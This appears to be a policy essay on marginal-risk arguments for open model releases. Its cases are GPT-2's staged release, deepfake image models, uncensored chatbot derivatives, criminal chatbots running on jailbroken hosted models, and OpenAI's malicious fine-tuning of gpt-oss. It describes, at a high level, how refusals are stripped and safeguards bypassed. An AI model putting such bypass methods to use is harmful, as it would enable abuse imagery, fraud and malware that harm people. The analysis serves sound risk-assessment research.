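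A pre-AI baseline becomes harder to use over time. Finding volunteers who do not normally use AI will get more difficult, and a search engine with built-in AI is no longer a pre-AI tool. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If ransomware grew because criminals found a better way to collect payment, an evaluator who simply compared today with 2023 would wrongly attribute the growth to AI models. The evaluator can instead imagine today's world without AI, which avoids that mistake but involves more guesswork each year.

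The objection applies fully to loss of control. A world without advanced AI has no risk of losing control of it, so the increase in risk relative to that world equals the absolute risk and is just as hard to estimate.

### Judging the rule

Critics also have a reply to developers who say that their own release changes little. They argue that a rule for everyone should be judged by what happens when everyone follows it. Each of the fifteen developers in the example can truthfully say that it added only 5%, but the rule they followed doubled the risk. The newsletter post says that it objects to making marginal risk the normal policy, not to individuals who reason that way.

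Jonathan Glover's doubts about asking "what if everyone did that?" have less force here than they did for the chemical weapons scientist. Each developer is "adding 5% to whatever is already there", a description that already includes what other developers have done, and fifteen such additions still double the total. The example also doesn't depend on Derek Parfit's puzzle of the two killers, because each developer did make a small difference.

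Other industries seldom let one company's poor safety record excuse another's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They mention an exception in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from another laboratory fairly low, but those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight that frontier AI developers don't have.

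One developer cannot adopt a rule for everyone, which weakens the argument from the rule. If it alone respects a ceiling, it prevents only its own 5% and gives up the benefits of its model while the others carry on. The Forum warns that a fixed standard could handicap developers whose rivals are less strict, and that those developers may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards. The argument therefore gives regulators and industry bodies a strong reason to set a common limit. It also gives a single developer a reason to support such a limit, but a weaker reason to act as if one already existed.

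### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for developers to say which baseline they use, as Alaga and Chen recommend. A reader who sees "no significant increase" could then tell whether the comparison is with 2023 or with last month. Alaga and Chen also want developers to be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates.

A developer could also report against a fixed baseline alongside the current one. In the example, the fifteenth developer would publish two figures, 5% above the present level and 108% above the start. The second figure would show the total increase. A fixed baseline would also show the change across the ten hacking models, even though each looked the same as its neighbour. Anthropic already used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments in 2025, according to the Forum. However, reporting alone would not stop a release.

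Stopping the ratchet requires a limit on total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that where AI worsens an existing threat, such as cyberattacks, a threshold should usually refer to the increase that AI causes. If that increase is measured from a pre-AI baseline, it includes the risk added by all models so far, so the threshold can still limit the total. Tse and colleagues use fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. They also want capability tests to trigger warnings sooner for open-weight models than for hosted ones, whose safeguards can reduce some of the risk.

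The limit needs a margin of safety, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises for any threshold. If the true level could be 20% higher than the estimate and must not exceed 150, releases should stop at an estimated 125. This allows four releases in the example instead of eight.

A ceiling would create problems of its own. It would reward haste, because the remaining room would go to whoever publishes first. Once a reckless developer had exceeded the ceiling, it would forbid even a model that added no risk, and the public would lose that model's benefits for no gain in safety. It is also unclear who would decide whether a risk is acceptable. The 2026 report finds no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgment on this before release.

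The Forum mentions a milder option, in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to verify this. That could help with hosted models, but it does much less for open weights, because current industry practice includes releasing models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

Alaga and Chen's last recommendation is to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Since nobody can withdraw the models, most of the reduction has to come from other measures, such as DNA screening, better account security and faster software repair. According to the 2026 report, known spending on such measures is small compared with investment in AI. Their benefits are spread across society, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. They also take time. If defences cut risk by 4% per round, as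 in the table, bringing it from 208 back to 150 would take eight rounds in which no release added risk.

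## GPT-2 in 2019: withholding after others had copied the model

Withholding a model may influence what other developers do later, even if it prevents no harm at the time. OpenAI gave this influence as one of its reasons for withholding GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019 and published in full that November. Two students at Brown University published a copy in late August, but OpenAI kept its full version private for more than two months after that.

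### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue coherently for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a version with about a twelfth of the parameters and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

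OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", although The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* repeats the common story that OpenAI used them. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and expected withholding only to limit who could do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It hoped the episode would serve as a case study, because AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish.

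In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and watching for harm between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, gives the dates and sizes. The last column comes from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found news stories written by each version.

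| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | No score |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | About half | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | 6.91 |

Four outside research groups, including one at Cornell, studied the larger versions before the public had them. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner had to report on its work every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

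In May 2019, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and wrote that this had informed its choice of what to release. This is an early form of the no-added-risk claim, but with a looser baseline, because OpenAI compared its model with those others could build as well as those they had published.

### Two copies

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it a week after the announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown, published their own copy.

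| | Leahy | Gokaslan and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 June 2019 | Late August 2019 |
| Computing power | Free from Google | Free from Google, worth about $50,000 |
| Other costs | €600–800 and about 200 hours of work | No figure |
| Quality | Far below GPT-2 | Similar to GPT-2 on most tests |
| Full-size weights | Withheld | Published |

Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a week of training on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. He had assumed that equal hardware and similar code would produce an equally good model. OpenAI then helped him measure his model properly, and his *Addendum* reports the results as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's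 model 109. On two other tests, his model's perplexity was about two and five times GPT-2's. He thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

In early June, the two models would have seemed comparable to anyone judging by parameter count. Solaiman and colleagues still describe both student projects as replications of GPT-2, although only the Brown project came close to it.

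Leahy explained his change of mind in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, published on 13 June. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees had taught him a good deal but had not persuaded him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, persuaded him in a later conversation. Leahy still stood by most of his case for publishing this particular model, but he came to accept that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. He thought they should be able to delay a release without ridicule or damage to their careers, even if their worry turned out to be mistaken. Otherwise, he feared, everyone would race to publish first.

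When he discovered that his model was poor, he was at first more inclined to publish it, since there was little left to fear. He held it back anyway and called the decision mostly symbolic, a way to show good faith before somebody succeeded where he had failed. His one practical reason was that another developer might save computing power by starting from his weights. But he had already published his code and a working model slightly larger than OpenAI's May release.

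Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *OpenGPT-2* and favoured publishing their copy of the model. They adapted the code of Grover, a model built by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI to generate and detect fake news, and rebuilt GPT-2's training data by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that many other people could copy it, since two students with no experience in language modelling had done so. They also thought that large language models were the best available means of detecting text from such models, so publishing one would help people detect it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

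The students were right that a small team could do it, but "easy" is a bit strong. They needed $50,000 worth of donated computing and somebody else's published code, and Leahy's attempt shows how a few wrong settings could ruin a copy. OpenAI's more modest prediction was reasonably accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no public release of a full-size model by that point in August. Withholding therefore delayed a public release by about six months, but only because several other groups also withheld their copies, some of them perhaps for commercial reasons.

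### The decision to publish the full model

From late August, anyone could download a model of GPT-2's size and approximate quality. The comparison of quality was based on perplexity, which does not measure how well a model writes propaganda or spam. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two language models with different strengths.

The OpenAI team had looked for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people showed little technical understanding, and the team thought that media coverage of the announcement had drawn their attention. If so, the public warning caused some of the interest it was meant to guard against. The team admitted that they could learn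 little from forums about governments or organised criminals, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Nine months of watching the smaller versions also couldn't show much about what people would do with the full one. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to write consistent propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

The credibility scores made OpenAI more willing to release the 1.5B model. In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI described the gain over the August version, only 0.19 points, as low. OpenAI was measuring marginal risk against its own previous model, which has the weakness that the ratchet critique identifies. Measured from the May version, the gain was 0.84 points, most of which had come with the August release.

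Detection was less reassuring. OpenAI had described its approach as "responsible disclosure", a term that *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces to computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw may keep it quiet until the maker has repaired it. GPT-2 had no such repair, so the delay could help mainly by giving people time to become more sceptical and to build tools that recognise generated text. A simple detector that OpenAI published in May correctly classified text from the full model 74% of the time under the least restrictive settings, and by November a better one reached about 95%.

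That was still too low to rely on. Suppose a website receives a million posts, a model wrote 1% of them, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both generated and genuine posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, fewer than one in ten would be. An attacker could also evade detection by fine-tuning the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews cut a detector's accuracy to 76%.

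It is hard to say whether the delay sped up this research or, as Cohen believed, slowed it down. In May, OpenAI had published about 250,000 sample outputs for each model size and setting, enough for outsiders to train a detector. But without the weights, they could not study how fine-tuning changed the full model's writing.

The student copies played a smaller part in the final decision than one might expect. Solaiman and colleagues attributed their confidence to the lack of observed misuse, the many beneficial uses, and what they had learned from partners and from discussions about publication norms. In their section on threats, they also wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. Their reason was that OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, and they did not mention the Brown copy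 there.

The copies also did not lead OpenAI to release the model sooner. In November it said that others had published larger language models since August, but that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last two months of withholding therefore have to be justified almost entirely by their effect on later decisions.

### The argument from precedent

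Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that if researchers ever build AI that matches human abilities in general, they will need many historical examples of how to handle dangerous work. Somebody has to create those examples, he argued, if none exist. Waiting for the first dangerous model would mean working out a procedure under pressure, with competitors close behind and large sums at stake. A developer that has practised on a fairly harmless model already has partners, legal agreements and a rough idea of what to test.

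Restraint may also spread between developers. A company willing to delay a risky release may fear that its rivals will not do so, and seeing one of them hold back makes it safer to do the same. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the impact of one decision to publish often depends on what others publish, but that OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies. Gokaslan and Cohen, who made one of those copies, tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers without success.

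Regulators can more easily require something that companies have already done. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, described GPT-2's staged release and proposed building on it. Under the proposal, a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors would decide who gets early access to a model, so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

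A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let d be the harm that withholding prevents directly and c the benefit that the public loses by waiting. Let H be the harm that restraint would prevent when some later model is truly dangerous, and Δp the change that today's decision makes to the probability of that later restraint. Withholding is then worthwhile if

d + Δp × H > c

If d is zero because a comparable model is public, and H is 500 times c, then withholding has a net benefit when it raises the chance of later restraint by more than 0.2 percentage points. This threshold is low, which is why the argument appeals to people who expect very dangerous models. But nobody could detect so small a change by studying one release, and withholding might instead lower the chance of later restraint.

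### Objections

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, and this suspicion was among their complaints. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because the company had done good work, made it look more impressive by withholding it, and could talk about saving the world.

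The charge matters for the argument from precedent whatever OpenAI's motives were. Withholding a model is evidence of a company's commitment to safety only if a less committed company would have released it. If withholding brings admiring headlines, a company with no interest in safety might do it too. OpenAI gave up little by withholding its model for the last two months, because the public already had a substitute, so competitors could not infer from those months that it would hold back a model worth billions. Leahy's decision is weak evidence for the same reason, since by then he knew that his model was poor.

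Defenders can reply that people could learn from withholding GPT-2 even if it changed no outcome, as they do from a fire drill. But everyone in a fire drill knows it is a drill, and much of the public took OpenAI's announcement as a warning of real danger despite its careful wording.

False alarms make the next warning less credible. When Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, it could point to thousands of serious software flaws the model had found. It later put a version with added safeguards on general sale, and Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, cited GPT-2 as an earlier example of the same routine. The loss of credibility has limits, though. According to The Decoder, the software developer Simon Willison told readers that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution about Mythos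 to be warranted.

Clark later had doubts about the forecast behind the decision. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlighted his remark that a person can correctly predict what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In another passage, quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark recommends arguing for a few ideas that would be good in any future rather than betting on one confident model of the risks. A short delay fits that advice better than a permanent refusal to publish, because a developer that turns out to have been too cautious can still release the model.

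Other critics accepted that OpenAI was setting a precedent but thought it was a bad one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned at the time that a unilateral decision by a respected laboratory endangered the norm of open publication in language research. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, complained that such secrecy put academics at a big disadvantage, according to The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). In the formula, c therefore includes the benefits lost whenever a later developer cites safety to keep a harmless model private. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if this particular model was not especially risky, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*.

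### What can be traced to GPT-2

The clearest effects of withholding GPT-2 came within months. According to OpenAI's August follow-up, the developers of Grover adopted a similar staged release. Hugging Face decided not to publish a large conversational model based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator and pointed out that it was no larger than the versions of Grover and GPT-2 already public. Leahy's reversal is the best documented of these effects because he explained which argument had changed his mind.

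OpenAI also began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups. Salesforce tried out a process based on the project before publishing its language model CTRL in 2019, so the process did not always lead to withholding. The project later produced the Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a white paper with six recommendations. Naughton (2019) thought that if the row had one useful outcome, it was the growing recognition that the field needed agreed publication norms.

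Staged release itself spread less. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In The Decoder's view, the industry instead tested its models, added safeguards and then released them. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through a programming interface. The experience of 2019 may have influenced that decision, but selling access also makes money, so the decision does not show that the precedent worked.

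The link to more recent restraint, including that of some Chinese developers in 2026, is harder still to establish. Clark is one possible connection, since he left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which later restricted Mythos. But the flaws Mythos had found were reason enough for Anthropic to hold it back, whether or not anyone there was thinking of GPT-2. Leahy, by contrast, moved toward open release for a time. Improve the News Foundation's *Connor Leahy* notes that he co-founded EleutherAI, which became known for publishing open-weight language models.

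## Deepfake image models and unfiltered chatbots: what misusers build on

OpenAI searched for misuse of GPT-2 in 2019 and found people discussing it but nobody doing it. Researchers have since had plenty of actual misuse of image generators and chatbots to study, and misusers have had several generations of open-weight models to choose from. A later, comparable release adds little if misusers stay with the first model that meets their needs, but if they move to newer models, those presumably offer them something. Misusers do both, sometimes within a single service.

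### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its filtered successor

Stable Diffusion, published in 2022, was the first widely used open-weight image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, released version 2.0 in November, after version 1.5 had appeared in October. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 made sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce. The company had filtered the training data to limit nudity. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to stop people from generating either pictures of children or pornography.

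The filter removed so many ordinary pictures of people from the training data that Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew people badly, clothed or not, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers. Creative Bloq quoted users who called the update censorship, and others thought the model had got worse. According to The Decoder, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, replied that anyone who wanted adult content could fine-tune the model to produce it. In December, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a milder filter.

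None of this affected version 1.5. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that more than two years later it still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Version 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model from 2023, were the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, ahead of the filtered ones, and together had about 5 million downloads a month. Most of those downloads were surely innocent, and a model that draws people badly puts off illustrators as well as misusers. But a safer model reduces misuse only if misusers switch to it, and people who wanted nudity had no reason to.

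Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have weakened the safeguards of its successor. Users who disliked version 2.0 could go back to 1.5 for free, so Stability AI had a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

### Counting deepfake models

Hawkins and his co-authors, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how easily people could obtain a model that makes fake pictures of a particular real person. They used names, tags, descriptions and download figures, and generated no images.

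Between November 2022, when the image-model sharing site Civitai opened, and December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" to the popular site. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times. Of the hundred most downloaded, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy", but the share intended for sexual images is probably higher, because Civitai forbids sexual images of real people and uploaders therefore had a reason to hide a model's purpose.

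Four in five of these models were small add-on files that work only with a base model such as Stable Diffusion. According to the descriptions and tutorials Hawkins and colleagues read, someone can make one in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a powerful home computer. One enthusiast uploaded 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders contributed only one.

An add-on made for one base model does not normally work with another, so people who switch base models have to remake their add-ons. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator, and the number of celebrity models uploaded to Civitai jumped that month. By December it had reached almost 2,400 a month, nearly twice the average since the site opened. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better pictures and the low cost of customising it.

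For a closer comparison, they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those that few people used, and reviewed the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged about 2,080 to be deepfake generators, and 96% of these depicted women. Nearly all the downloads came from Civitai.

| On Civitai, to December 2024 | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
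| Models examined | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Deepfake generators among them | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of the deepfake generators | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Time available to collect downloads | About 25 months | About 5 months |

In the table, deepfake models built on Flux attracted almost as many downloads in five months as those built on Stable Diffusion had in two years. The table probably exaggerates Flux's share, because the search caught only models with the base model's name in the title. In 2023 most of the site used Stable Diffusion, so uploaders had little reason to put "SD" in a title, whereas a Flux add-on needed the label. The 1.5 million downloads in the table are only a tenth of the 14.9 million for all celebrity models. The jump in total uploads is better evidence because it does not depend on how people named their files.

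The jump is consistent with the no-added-risk claim, which covers only comparable models, because Flux made better pictures than the open models before it. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already produce fake nudes, so an evaluator who checked only whether a public model could do that would have called Flux comparable. For this kind of misuse, a useful comparison would have to include how realistic the pictures are and how cheaply people can customise the model.

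The number of new victims is also unclear. Some of the Flux add-ons must depict women whom Stable Diffusion add-ons already depicted. In those cases, Flux made the fakes more convincing without increasing the number of people depicted.

### Child abuse imagery and the demand for realism

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to Desmarais (2026) in Euronews. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. A still-image model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not make realistic full-motion video on its own, so offenders had evidently taken up newer tools.

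These figures count what analysts found, and AI-generated material is still a small part of their work. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The charity handled 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

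Offenders seem to want the most realistic model they can get. An IWF analyst quoted by the charity CARE (2026) said that dark web forum users greet every new development in generative AI with delight because it makes the images more realistic and more severe. Realism also increases the harm. The IWF's analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. Investigators who cannot tell may search for a child who does not exist or overlook a real victim.

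The IWF says these offenders prefer open models because they want to work offline and unobserved. They warn each other against hosted services, which could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who uses one. The baseline for this threat should therefore exclude closed models, even if the best one makes far better video than any open model. These offenders gain an ability mainly when somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. The IWF reports an estimate that open models are several months behind commercial ones, and expects offenders to benefit as open models catch up. A developer could lengthen that delay by withholding an unusually realistic video model, but only until another developer published a similar one.

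### Chatbots with their refusals removed

Most chat models are trained to refuse some requests, so people who want an unfiltered chatbot look for a modified copy of an open-weight model, called a derivative, with the refusals removed. Three research groups have counted these derivatives.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 collections of model files. Because such labels are weak evidence of how a model behaves, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80% of the requests on average and the ordinary ones with 19%. Small modified models sometimes complied as readily as much larger ones.

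*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead traced how models descend from one another, using a wider definition that includes base models that never had refusals. The newest count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original derivatives and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. It used GPT-5 to sort the models and did not check GPT-5's accuracy against human judgments.

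| Count | Data up to | Models found | Most common families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | Llama 53%, Mistral 22%, Qwen2 10%, among the 5,294 with technical details |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Llama 51%, Qwen at least 18% |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 11,635 | Llama and Qwen about 30% each, Gemma 10%, Mistral 9% |

The rows don't form a trend because their methods differ too much, but two of the counts also show change over time. According to 10a Labs, 1% of new unfiltered models were built on Chinese models in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. The share then settled a little below half. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share rose from 17% before March 2025 to 32% afterwards, while Google's Gemma rose from 4% to 12%.

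People also modify new models quickly. Sokhansanj found that the number of derivatives jumped after the releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's first model that autumn, and grew more slowly when fewer notable base models came out. In the 10a Labs data, one account published unfiltered versions of models from 72 base families in 79 days.

Microsoft's Phi is an exception. Its share fell from 3.5% to 1.4% even though Microsoft kept publishing new versions. Sokhansanj suspects that Phi's refusals are harder to remove. If so, a developer could make a release less attractive to misusers without withholding it. But Phi may simply have been less popular.

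Rapid modification is weak evidence that misusers need the newer models. Derivative makers are often hobbyists who convert whatever is popular, and 10a Labs attributes the move to Qwen to its wide use, not to a preference for Chinese models. Conversion also became trivial in late 2025, when somebody released a tool that non-experts could use, and the number of original derivatives rose from about 89 a month to 338. If Alibaba had withheld one Qwen model, the same people would probably have converted a Llama, Gemma or Mistral model of about the same size. The claim that release adds no risk looks strong here, at least for models that fit on a laptop. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the total, and several developers publish models in that range.

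### What services run on

Working services are better evidence of which models misusers choose. Lin and colleagues identified the unfiltered models behind 52 web applications by checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. Most of the applications offered sexual role-play, and ten helped with hacking or malicious code. The most common model was MythoMax-L2-13b, a derivative of Llama 2, found in 18 applications. Six used a derivative of Mixtral, which Mistral had released in December 2023. Both models were old by AI standards when the study came out in August 2025, but they were evidently good enough for these services.

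10a Labs also found older models still in use among 1,643 applications whose code is public. A family of unfiltered derivatives called Dolphin powered 30% of the applications. Developers chose it partly because a popular program for running models offers it ready to install. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as openly malicious, including two tools for hacking and malware that one developer had built on the Mixtral version of Dolphin. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

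But services that use old models often offer newer ones too. Nearly four in five of the web applications Lin and colleagues studied offered more than one model. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with over 14,000 active users, ran Dolphin models built on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B under new names to conceal their origin. Its more expensive subscriptions, which cost up to $99.99 a month, added GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 (released only in January 2025) and features such as voice calls.

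Another company, Venice.ai, paid Dolphin's creator for an unfiltered version of a newer Mistral model, although older Dolphin models were free. Paying for a newer model is better evidence of its value than downloading one, because downloads are free. This does not show that the newer models caused more harm, because Venice also sells access to mainstream models, and many of its customers may only want a smarter chatbot that does not lecture them.

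The history of criminal chatbots is similar, except that many of their sellers no longer need open weights. An earlier study, *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024), described two kinds of service that sold phishing emails and malicious code. Some sellers misused commercial interfaces such as OpenAI's, while others ran unfiltered open models, including a derivative of Llama 2.

WormGPT, the best known of these services, made headlines in August 2023. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, it ran on GPT-J, which EleutherAI had published in 2021. WormGPT's maker was therefore using a two-year-old model when better open ones were available. WormGPT later shut down, but other sellers took over its name. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that researchers at the security company Cato Networks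 traced one variant, advertised in October 2024, to Mixtral and another, advertised in February 2025, to xAI's commercial model Grok.

More recent services often pass requests to somebody else's hosted model. KawaiiGPT, which security companies described in November 2025, relied on DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K2, according to Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. Kimi K2 was then about four months old. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, whose sellers claimed to have their own model, depended on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Advertisements are therefore a poor guide to which models criminals use, and Trend Micro judges that services in this market often fall short of their branding.

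Withholding weights therefore achieves less against phishing and simple malicious code, since sellers can get similar help from hosted models. It still has some effect, because a service that loses its account with a hosted model, as Google says some have, must find another supplier, while a service that runs open weights does not have to. Such a service can also keep finding models after a takedown. Hugging Face no longer carries the account that made 936 of the repackaged copies in the 10a Labs count, but other copies remain elsewhere.

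### What download counts cannot show

Download figures are an unreliable measure of misuse. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who rents a new computer every day may download the same file each time, and an application with thousands of users may need only one copy. The figures also leave out private exchanges. In December 2025 the IWF examined a dark web forum that offered 202 custom models, none of which would appear in a public site's statistics if offenders passed them directly to each other.

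The download figures also don't show what people used the models for. The most downloaded model in the count by Lin and colleagues was the original Mistral 7B, with 20 million downloads. It was counted as unfiltered because Mistral had released it without safeguards, but most people who downloaded it were presumably building ordinary software. In Sokhansanj's narrower search, all the modified models together had 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for a single ordinary Qwen model.

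A download also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Someone who downloaded a Flux deepfake model may have switched from Stable Diffusion, used both, or never made a fake image before. The person who switched may have made better pictures of the same victim, and the newcomer may have targeted a new victim, but each added one to the count. The same problem arose in the earlier worked example, where the harm from a second model depended on how many people the first had already equipped.

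Surveys of victims would come closer to measuring harm. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Researchers could repeat such a survey before and after a major release to see whether more people were affected, but they would still have to work out which model was responsible.

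## OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025: measuring a release against existing open models

A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to estimate the added risk in advance, before download counts or surveys of victims are available. The most detailed published attempt is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues at OpenAI released in August 2025 alongside gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. They made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and compared the result with open models that were already public. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. Their comparison was with the models of mid-2025, and today's open models are much more capable.

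### The attacker and the two questions

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can modify. OpenAI's researchers therefore used malicious fine-tuning, training the model further themselves to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which left its general abilities intact. They then trained it on material from the field being tested and on using tools such as a web browser. They did not publish the resulting models.

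The study assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the means to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who had that ability would gain little from the release. What the assumed attacker lacks is probably expertise more than money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model, which the study tested, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

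OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. High is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, it means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from High there and that a little more training would not change that.

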